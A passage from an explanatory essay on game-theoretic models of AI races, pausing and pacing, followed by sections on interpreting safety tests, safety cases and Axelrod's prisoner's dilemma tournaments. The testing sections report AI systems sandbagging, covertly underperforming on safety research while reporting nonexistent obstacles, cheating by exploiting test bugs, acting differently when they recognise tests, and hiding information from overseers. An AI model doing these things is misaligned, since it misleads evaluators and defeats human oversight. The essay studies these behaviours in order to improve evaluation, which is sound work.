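In the model, public knowledge is safer except when small leads decide the race. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge becomes riskier at an *m* of 6, where a lead of 0.2 gives about a 77% chance of winning. Even in a perfectly decisive race, public knowledge is riskier only if capabilities vary enough. At maximum enmity, their range has to be more than three times the performance a state gives up to be fully safe.

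So far only the winner's safety has counted. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states' safety counts equally, safety falls to 55% of what it would be if only the winner's safety counted (unless the states would otherwise have been fully safe). This version probably fits AI better, since a developer that is behind can still have a serious accident.

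Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer historical examples. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results openly. As the uncertainty shrank, work became more secretive and speed took priority over safety. This fits the claim that decisive races are more dangerous, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their model, and the United States had also entered the war in the meantime. In the space race, the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 led President Eisenhower to prioritise the delayed American satellite programme, which suggests that public news can speed up a close race.

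A planner using these results has to judge how decisive an AI race would be. A lead of a few months might decide the race if AI systems take over most AI research, but it might not if rivals can quickly copy one another's results. Reasonable people disagree about this, so the case for publishing capabilities rests on a deeply uncertain assumption.

### When self-interested developers will pace

In the models described so far, each side chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after the leaders of several AI companies called for pacing in September 2026, and asked whether profit-maximising companies could manage it without government intervention.

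Each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the progress it has accumulated. Safety research and institutions can cope with capabilities up to a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, a disaster can happen. The yearly rate of disaster, called the hazard, may increase with the company's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

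A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. Take an invented case in which α is 10% a year, β is 6%, *g* is one half, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both companies race, their profits grow by 4% a year until a disaster. If both pace along the threshold, profits grow by 2% a year without risk. If *r* is the rate at which the companies discount future profits, the values per unit of current profit are:

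- Joint pacing: 1/(*r* − 2%)
- Joint racing: 1/(*r* + hazard − 4%)

These are equal when the hazard is 2% a year. Below 2%, joint pacing can't last. A company that breaks away faces the same risk as if both raced, and it earns at least as much because its rival may stay behind. At 2% or above, joint pacing is an equilibrium.

Above 2%, however, always racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds 5%. A leader that slows to half speed gives up 5 percentage points of yearly profit growth, so against a rival that always races, it gains by slowing only if the hazard is above 5%. Between 2% and 5%, the companies could end up either racing or pacing, even though both would be better off pacing. Pacing is still an equilibrium above 5%.

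Worst-case assumptions do the most damage in the middle range. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that is slightly ahead decides whether to slow down at the safety threshold. If the rival will always race, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit flow and racing is worth 0.3448, so a leader that assumes the worst races. But if the rival would start pacing once it caught up, slowing down would be worth about 0.370 by the same formulas.

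The leader would thus risk 0.005 for a chance to gain 0.025. Slowing down is better in expectation if the leader thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to reciprocate. It is also the better choice under minimax regret, since the largest regret is 0.005 for slowing down and 0.025 for racing. Maximin does not take this difference into account because it depends only on the payoffs against a rival that never slows down.

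Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient companies all make pacing easier to sustain. They may not be enough if companies start late, because systems already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause. Once companies are far enough above it, they do worse by waiting for safety to catch up than by racing on. A plan to "pace when it becomes necessary" could therefore start too late.

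### Hidden capabilities

AI companies usually have internal models that outsiders haven't seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead throughout the lag before its rival can respond, so a longer lag makes cheating more attractive. Applying their formulas to the invented case, with a discount rate of 10%, gives these results:

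| Hazard per year | Is joint pacing an equilibrium without a lag? | Is always racing an equilibrium without a lag? | Longest lag at which joint pacing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | Yes | None |
| 2.1% | Yes | Yes | 5 months |
| 2.5% | Yes | Yes | 2.2 years |
| 3% | Yes | Yes | 4.8 years |
| 6% | Yes | No | Any length |

A few months of secrecy can ruin pacing when the hazard is barely high enough to justify it. The times would also be shorter in a faster industry. If all the yearly rates were ten times as high, the 4.8 years would shrink to less than six months. With any lag, joint racing remains an equilibrium in this version no matter how high the hazard is.

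Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company. This conclusion assumes that internal models are harmless until deployment. If they can cause accidents earlier, the evaluator would also have to watch for those.

A bigger difficulty is that the model assumes both companies know the hazard and the safety threshold. If one company estimates the hazard at 1% and the other at 6%, the first has no reason to pace even if it trusts the second completely. An evaluator can tell them how fast each is moving, but they would still need to agree on how dangerous the technology is.

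### Slow detection and rivals that may never stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can only race or stop for good. The risk comes from developing the technology and ends when both companies have stopped. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, and the risk is high enough, a company left racing alone will choose to stop too. Its rival knows this, so it can safely stop first.

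If it takes time to notice a stop, the company that stops first loses ground while its rival races on, and the risk of disaster continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both companies race until disaster strikes. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 1 per unit of time, so if the unit is a year, the expected time to disaster is one year. Stopping together is worth 10 years of current profit, racing forever about 1.2 years, and stopping while the rival never does about 0.7. In this example, the equilibrium in which both race exists only if the average delay is longer than 15 years, because the danger is so extreme and each company knows that the other is rational.

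Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each company might be a "crazy type" that never stops. A government convinced that advanced AI is harmless could act the same way without being irrational. The companies can agree to stop at the same moment, but each is then tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Alternatively, one company can stop first and hope that the other follows.

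In the same example, suppose each company thinks the other is about 8% likely to be rational. Detection speed then has a surprising effect:

- With an average delay of three years, stopping together is an equilibrium, because waiting for confirmation takes too long and is too dangerous.
- With a delay of one year, waiting is cheap enough to be tempting, but going first still doesn't pay. Every equilibrium ends in disaster.
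- With a delay of six months, going first pays if the rival will stop as soon as it notices, so racing forever is no longer the certain result.

Better monitoring could therefore make the outcome worse before improving it. In this example, that happens only when trust is below about 12%. When trust is 20%, faster detection does not destroy the chance to stop. Less dangerous technology requires more trust. With a one-year delay, lowering the hazard from 1 to 0.6 raises the trust needed to avoid certain disaster from 11% to 25%.

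### Two opposite conclusions about catastrophe

A higher hazard made cooperation easier in both of Fudenberg and Koh's main models. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to whether developers deploy AGI. If one player leads by deploying first and the other follows, their payoffs are:

- Lead: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I
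- Follow: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

V is the value of AGI, S is the follower's share, π is the probability that the system is safe, D is each side's loss in a catastrophe, and I is the cost of deployment. The term (1 − π) × D appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them.

Suppose V is 50, D is 100, I is 10, S is 0 and π is one half. Leading yields −35 and following yields −50, so a rational player deploys even though it expects a loss. If D is 1,000, the payoffs are −485 and −500, and the player still deploys. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". When D is 100, leading beats following if V is above 20 and has a positive expected payoff if V is above 120, so the region lies between 20 and 120. Raising D to 200 moves the upper limit to 220.

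The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys, which in this example would yield 0 for now. Tan defends the omission by treating the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way. He contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race starts and cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the first mover's advantage.

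Tan's conclusion follows if the rival would deploy at the same moment and with the same accident risk whatever the developer does, but assuming this rules out the restraint that the model is supposed to test. Whether the rival might wait a little also matters on Tan's own terms, because he assumes that more research time makes AGI safer. If a joint delay raised π from 50% to 60%, each player's expected loss from catastrophe would fall from 50 to 40, and D would no longer cancel.

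Tan's analysis is more persuasive about developers who trust their own safety work more than their rivals'. Suppose a developer thinks its system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance. If D is 100, the 10-point difference makes leading worth an extra 10, enough to cover the cost of deployment. The more such a developer fears catastrophe, the sooner it wants to deploy. Two developers could both reason this way, although at least one would be wrong about having the safer system.

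*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose once between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states C, which can be greater than 1. The winner's advantage ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing.

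Their formulas show how large C has to be before a state pauses. The figures below are for two equally capable states:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty about who will win | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | Moderate (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | Low (0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause. This middle range has the same structure as the game in which maximin led both sides to race.

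Another problem is that unequal states may respond differently to the same C. In a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty and a lead of 0.2, a C of 3 is enough to make the leader pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard would need a C of about 3.6 to hold back, so it races even if the leader has paused. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". A leader that paused alone to set an example would give the laggard a chance to win.

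The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it can be developed safely. Its main weakness is that a state that pauses can still win the race. In the first row of the table, a state that pauses while its equally capable rival races has an 18% chance of winning, and winning safely. A state that obeyed a moratorium on superintelligence would have no chance of building it first. The model therefore fits slower, safer development better than a complete stop, and it overstates how attractive it would be to stop unilaterally.

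Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see uncontrolled AI as costly, citing opinion polls, open letters and the founding of government safety institutes since 2023. This evidence suggests growing concern, but it doesn't show whether a government thinks C is 1 or 10, and the model's recommendations are very different in those two cases.

The two papers disagree mainly because Roussel and colleagues let both sides hold back, while Tan compares only leading with following. Also, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses while its rival races may still win and thereby prevent the catastrophe, whereas Tan assumes that a follower has no effect on the risk. If one developer's restraint would mainly lead another to pursue the same dangerous project, Tan's assumption is closer to the truth.

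### Which advice holds up

Making it less rewarding to pull ahead helps in all these models, for example by sharing the benefits of AGI or preventing a small technical lead from becoming decisive. Tan calculates how much sharing would make deployment serve the two sides' joint interests. In the numerical example with D at 100, the follower would have to receive about 45% of the value. As an alternative, he proposes making the leader post collateral worth twice the loss each side would suffer in a catastrophe, which the leader would forfeit if it deployed without safety certification. He accepts that nobody could post that much against global ruin, so the collateral is more plausible for smaller disasters.

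Making it less painful to fall behind reduces the incentive to race in the models by Emery-Xu and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues, and Tan, but it can have the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model. There, if a rival's progress reduces a company's profits by 4% a year instead of 6%, the hazard needed for joint pacing rises from 2% to 3%. The companies tolerate more danger because racing together is more profitable. A policy that only protected the loser's income could therefore undermine pacing between companies, even if a similar policy would weaken the incentive to race in a winner-takes-all contest between states.

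Persuading rivals that AI is dangerous usually helps if they can wait together. It can backfire with a rival that thinks its own safety work is superior, for the reason Tan gives. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, it can also backfire if the danger from existing technology persists after everyone stops. Companies that already face a high background risk then have less future profit to protect, so they may race for longer. Convincing them that further development will increase the risk would be more useful in that case.

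The advice on transparency depends on what is revealed. Rivals who learn that they are almost level can cut safety, and Tan expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race but to set off a sprint when one side sees that the other is about to deploy. Confirming that a rival is keeping to an agreed speed is more helpful, because it exposes cheating sooner. An inspector could perhaps confirm that both developers are below an agreed limit without revealing how close they are to each other. None of these models tests that arrangement, and where trust is very low, faster detection could still be too slow to work.

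When both racing and pacing are possible equilibria, conditional pacing does better than always racing or always pacing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the companies can sustain pacing because each would resume racing if the other broke away, so a developer needs to be able to restart quickly and to let its rival know it can. Pausing whatever the rival does makes sense only when the danger is high, and even then a developer that is behind may exploit the pause. If the rival is certain to race, racing is also the better choice in most of the models unless the danger is extreme.

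Planners are rarely certain of this, and they can justify testing whether a rival will slow down without much confidence that it will. The break-even chance of reciprocation was 50% in the invented game and 17% for Fudenberg and Koh's slight leader. These figures depend heavily on the payoffs, and a developer with more to lose from falling behind would need better odds. But using maximin in effect sets the chance of reciprocation at zero, and a planner should have evidence about the particular rival before doing that.

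## Planning around an AI system whose behaviour is unknown

The race models mostly treat the danger from a new AI system as a number the players know. In practice, developers have to estimate it, largely by testing, and a test can mislead them. The system may be capable of more than it managed during the test, or it may behave differently once people are using it.

### What a developer learns from a pass

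Suppose a developer's advisers put the chance that a new system is unsafe anywhere from 5% to 50%. A safe system passes the developer's test 95% of the time. Nobody knows how often an unsafe system would pass, since it might recognise the test, and estimates run from 20% to 90%. If *p* is the chance that the system is unsafe and *b* is the chance that an unsafe system passes, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system is unsafe after it has passed:

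P(unsafe | pass) = *p* × *b* / (*p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × 0.95)

With the most optimistic values (5% and 20%), the test lowers the estimate from 5% to about 1%. With the most pessimistic (50% and 90%), the estimate falls only from 50% to about 49%.

Now suppose the developer will deploy only if the chance is below 20% at every value in its range. This amounts to maxmin expected utility, because the developer acts on the most pessimistic probability it takes seriously. Even a pass can't satisfy this rule, so the test won't change the developer's decision to hold the system back. If the developer could show that an unsafe system passes at most 20% of the time, the upper end would fall to about 17% and a pass would be enough. A pass would be enough for any *b* up to about 24%. The developer should therefore focus on finding out how often the test misses unsafe systems, for example by trying it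 on models it has deliberately trained to misbehave.

Running the same test again is a poor substitute. Even if the runs were independent, and an unsafe system passed 90% of the time, it would take 26 passes in a row to bring the upper end below 20%. A safe system would pass 26 times in a row only about a quarter of the time. The runs are also unlikely to be independent if the system can recognise the test.

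### Capabilities that tests miss

A test of whether a system can do a dangerous task is conclusive only if the system succeeds. A system that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have had poor tools or unclear instructions, or it may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call "sandbagging". O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* lists sandbagging among the ways a system could appear less dangerous than it is.

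In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a system completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard setup, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

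| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

If a government had set a trigger at 40 hours, Sol would not have met it under METR's usual method but would have under either of the other two. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol could do honestly, while counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

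METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. This seems reasonable, but it means an outside evaluator had to rely partly on the developer's own results. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR reports that the staff didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

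A later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, performed worse on coding tasks when researchers described them as safety research rather than capabilities research. According to Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI researchers noticed that the model abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks under each description. It met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half.

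Marcus Williams, who described the work, had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. The motive matters a lot for deciding how to retrain the model. For a planner estimating capabilities, the more immediate problem is that a tester who used only the safety description would have scored the model more than a third too low.

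### How often AI systems recognise tests

In the example, *b* depends on evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that someone is testing it. Suppose an unsafe system passes 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test and always passes when it does. If it recognises half of all tests, *b* is 60% and the upper end after a pass is about 39%. The result meets the 20% rule only if the system recognises fewer than one test in twenty.

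When asked, leading models can tell tests from real use much better than chance. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family of models the newest scored highest.

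These scores measure what models can do when questioned, so they don't show how often a model thinks about being tested during a task. Researchers can look for that in the reasoning that models write before they answer. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put the rate at 1 to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for an experimental model. But the rate depends heavily on the test. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo finding of up to a third for the same Claude model in tests of scheming.

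Written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because the model may do so without mentioning it. In June 2026 Anthropic described evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as significant and not always put into words. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, it also examined the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit records showed awareness connected to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The company's report gave little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. To estimate *b*, a planner needs that information more than the 43% figure.

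Other developers have the same problem. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes a large increase in awareness in Google's model, with unclear effects. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can recognise tests. A developer may therefore be wrong about its rival's systems as well as its own, even if the rival honestly shares its test results.

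Evaluators sometimes conclude that they can't give a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the findings would have been unreliable.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A system can notice a test and still behave as usual, so awareness alone doesn't make a test useless. But awareness can change behaviour. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment in which they edited models' written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being tested led the models to take more covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the people they worked for, and adding such thoughts led them to take fewer. Anthropic found something similar when it altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According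 to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it more likely to misbehave in some of the situations designed to tempt it.

Both results suggest that tests make models look safer than they are, but later work is less consistent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who added and removed similar thoughts in models with public weights and found small effects at most. It also cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that the effect varied in size and even direction between models.

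In November 2026, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' conduct in a safety test with their conduct in similar real situations. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' success rates at respecting warnings were 10 to 37 percentage points lower in the test than in real coding work. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57 to 84% of test runs and 5 to 24% of real ones.

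Hsu and Arnesen think that the models often misunderstood the purpose of the test. Models that correctly guessed it measured respect for warnings succeeded 61% of the time. Those that thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions, and so had a reason to distrust warnings, succeeded 23% of the time. This is only a correlation, but the researchers also ran an experiment. Telling models that they were being tested made no significant difference to their scores, whereas telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the scores substantially in opposite directions. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

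A pass is also weaker evidence of safety if safe systems often fail the test. If safe systems in the invented example passed only 60% of the time instead of 95%, the upper end of the range for the probability that the system is unsafe would be 25% after a pass, even if unsafe systems passed at most 20% of the time, and the developer would still hold the system back.

The newest models may also differ from those that researchers studied a few months earlier. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls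 it very tentative.

It does make good test results harder to interpret. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, and said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that in newer tests by the company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring in 0.8% of cases, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra may have learned to behave better, or to recognise this kind of test. Either would produce a low score, so the developer needs a different kind of evidence to tell which happened.

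### Making tests more informative

One approach is to make tests resemble ordinary use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, by OpenAI researchers, tests a new model in simulated real use to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. For 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's record did. It also predicted the rate better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all four cases that allowed a comparison. The models suspected they were being tested about as rarely in the simulation as in real use.

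Simulating conversations is best suited to finding fairly common faults. If a developer simulates 100,000 independent conversations and sees no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. At a million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 30 disasters daily. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also explains that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

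Researchers with access to a model's internals may also be able to make it behave during a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity to remove that difference. This worked on a model whose hidden behaviour the researchers had created themselves. To try it on a company's newest system, outside evaluators would need much deeper access than they usually get.

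### Acting as if the danger is present

A precautionary developer acts as if a danger is present until the evidence rules it out. Since tests can miss a dangerous capability, the developer applies the safeguards for it before anyone has shown that the system has it. The opposite approach is to go ahead until somebody shows that the system is dangerous.

In the invented example, a permissive developer holds a system back only if the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 20% at every value in the range. A precautionary developer deploys a system only if that chance is below 20% at every value. The weak test passes 20 to 90% of unsafe systems, and the strong test passes at most 20%. Each test passes 95% of safe systems.

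| Test and result | Chance that the system is unsafe | Permissive developer | Precautionary developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test, pass | 1% to 49% | Deploys | Waits |
| Weak test, fail | 10% to 94% | Deploys | Waits |
| Strong test, pass | At most 17% | Deploys | Deploys |
| Strong test, fail | At least 46% | Waits | Waits |

The result of the weak test doesn't change either developer's decision, and the permissive developer deploys even if the system fails. With the strong test, the two developers always agree. People who disagree about precaution therefore share an interest in better tests.

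The case for precaution depends mainly on the stakes. Suppose that deploying a safe system is worth 10, deploying an unsafe one is worth −40, and waiting is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the system is unsafe, the expected value of deploying is 10 − 50*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 20%. If deploying an unsafe system were worth −400 instead, the developer should deploy only when *p* is below about 2.4%, and a pass on the strong test would no longer be enough. Another reason to wait is that the developer can still deploy later, whereas it may be unable to undo a catastrophe.

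Waiting also has downsides, including lost revenue and delayed benefits such as new medicines. If these losses total 5, the threshold rises from 20% to 30%. A precautionary rule can also hold back a safe system indefinitely if no available test could show that it is safe, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that some tests exaggerate the danger.

Developers are probably most concerned that waiting would let a less careful rival get ahead. Suppose a rival will deploy if the developer waits, the rival's system is 40% likely to be unsafe, and an accident would again mean a loss of 40 for the developer. Waiting now has an expected value of −16, so deploying is better as long as *p* is below 52%. Even the precautionary developer would deploy after its system passed the weak test, because its worst-case estimate of *p* is 49%.

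This reasoning assumes that deploying first would stop the rival. If the rival will deploy anyway, the developer loses the 16 either way, and the threshold goes back to 20%. Developers should therefore have some evidence that the rival's system is worse and that going first would prevent its deployment. As in Tan's model, each side could believe that the other's system is the worse one.

A careful country or company may also catch up with one that adopts AI earlier. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that AI accidents may become routine and that what matters is the benefit left after subtracting the losses they cause. Suppose an early adopter gains 10 a year from AI and loses 4 to accidents, while a more careful one starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only 1. The careful one's total net benefit catches up six years after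 the early adopter starts and is larger from then on.

Jackson's argument is strongest for futures in which accidents are damaging but survivable. It concerns how people adopt AI more than how fast developers build it. It would fail if the first developer gained a decisive lead within those six years. Careful adopters may also suffer from other people's accidents if these spread through shared networks.

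### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain requires safety cases from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. An AI developer would start with a main claim, such as "this system will not cause a serious accident if we use it inside the company", and divide it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The developer must also state the assumptions behind each claim.

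If a regulator or the company's board requires a safety case, the developer has to show that the system is safe enough before deploying it. Without that requirement, a critic who wants to stop the deployment has to show that the system is dangerous, often without access to it. Requiring a safety case therefore moves the decision from the permissive column of the table to the precautionary one. The developer is better placed than a critic to make the case because it usually has most of the evidence and the money to collect more. But somebody else should judge the argument, because the developer has the strongest reason to want a favourable answer.

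OpenAI began a pilot of this kind of outside scrutiny in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's statement that the work will complement its safety cases, and lists four claims that Apollo Research will assess over four months:

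- Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covertly working against their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claims partly depend on one another. If the reasoning behind subversion is hard to detect, a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence, because researchers could have missed attempts at subversion. A reviewer who checked each claim separately might overlook this. Also, if a safety case needs four claims to be true and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%, so the developer in the example would still have to wait.

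A safety case should also specify what evidence would defeat it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have changed its mind. A developer that decides this only after seeing the results can describe almost any score as acceptable.

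New evidence should also be able to weaken a safety case after deployment. In its report on the Mythos 5.1 generation, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. A safety case could set out in advance how to respond to such a change, such as by limiting a model's use until reviewers have reassessed the case.

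## Experiments and tournaments with unknown opponents

The race models couldn't show whether a rival would reciprocate a slowdown, because each result depended on the modeller's assumptions about the rival. Researchers can also have people or computer programs play against unfamiliar opponents. They can then observe the behaviour that a modeller would have to assume, although they still choose the payoffs.

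### Axelrod's tournaments

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the tournaments political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. Defecting scores more in a single round whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players get 1 point each when they could have had 3. In a repeated game, they can respond to each other's earlier choices.

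Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play the repeated game. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and Axelrod ranked them by average score. Entrants didn't know which opponents their programs would meet. The first tournament had 14 entries, and the winner was tit for tat, which is about the simplest version of conditional pacing. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

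The second tournament had 63 programs, written by people who knew the results of the first. Unlike the first entrants, they didn't know how long each match would last, so they couldn't plan to defect in the final round. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod said it won because it never defected first, retaliated promptly, resumed cooperating when its opponent did, didn't try to beat its opponent, and was easy to understand. Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in any single match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It had the highest average score because it did well with cooperative programs and lost little to the others.

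In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original programs working again and reran the tournament 25,000 times, because some programs make random choices. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which Axelrod had ranked third, won 31%. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so with different random choices Borufsen's program could have won and become the most famous strategy in the field.

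### Accidents and forgiveness

Tit for tat does badly when there is "noise", meaning that players sometimes defect by accident. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, just as the first goes back to cooperating. From then on they take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In a long enough match, the pair spends about a quarter of the time cooperating, half taking turns defecting and a quarter in mutual defection, however rare the accidents are. Each player then averages 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose at random.

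Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare three remedies. One is generosity, which means leaving some defections unpunished. If both players forgive a third of defections, an accidental defection causes two retaliations on average before one player forgives. Forgiving more often would let an opponent gain by defecting. An opponent that defects once gains 2 points (5 instead of 3), then loses 3 (0 instead of 3) if the generous player retaliates. If the generous player retaliates two-thirds of the time, the expected loss is 2 points, equal to the gain.

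Another remedy is contrition. A contrite player that has defected by accident accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn, which ends the cycle. The third remedy is Pavlov, a strategy that switches its choice whenever the last payoff was low. Two Pavlov players recover from an accident within two rounds, but Pavlov cooperates every other round with an opponent that always defects. Wu and Axelrod found generous tit for tat highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. When the other players had adapted, contrite tit for tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly.

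Contrition works only if the player knows that it defected. It would suit a developer that breaks a pacing agreement by mistake, say because one of its teams trains a larger model than the agreement allows. It doesn't help if the developer has kept the agreement and a faulty monitor reports a breach, because the rival's retaliation then looks unprovoked. Generosity helps in both cases. With the sensitive trigger in the earlier example, only 31% of alarms were real, so a developer that resumed racing after every alarm would usually be punishing a rival that had kept the agreement.

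Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance that any move would flip. Cooperation fell from 75% of moves to 65%, and tit for tat lost first place to a program that cooperated in 61% of moves, slightly less than average. Taking advantage of opponents may work better in this field because people wrote the programs for a game without noise, which could explain why the result seems to contradict the advice to be generous. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair to the original authors, many of whom would have added error correction if they had known about the noise.

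### How much depends on who enters

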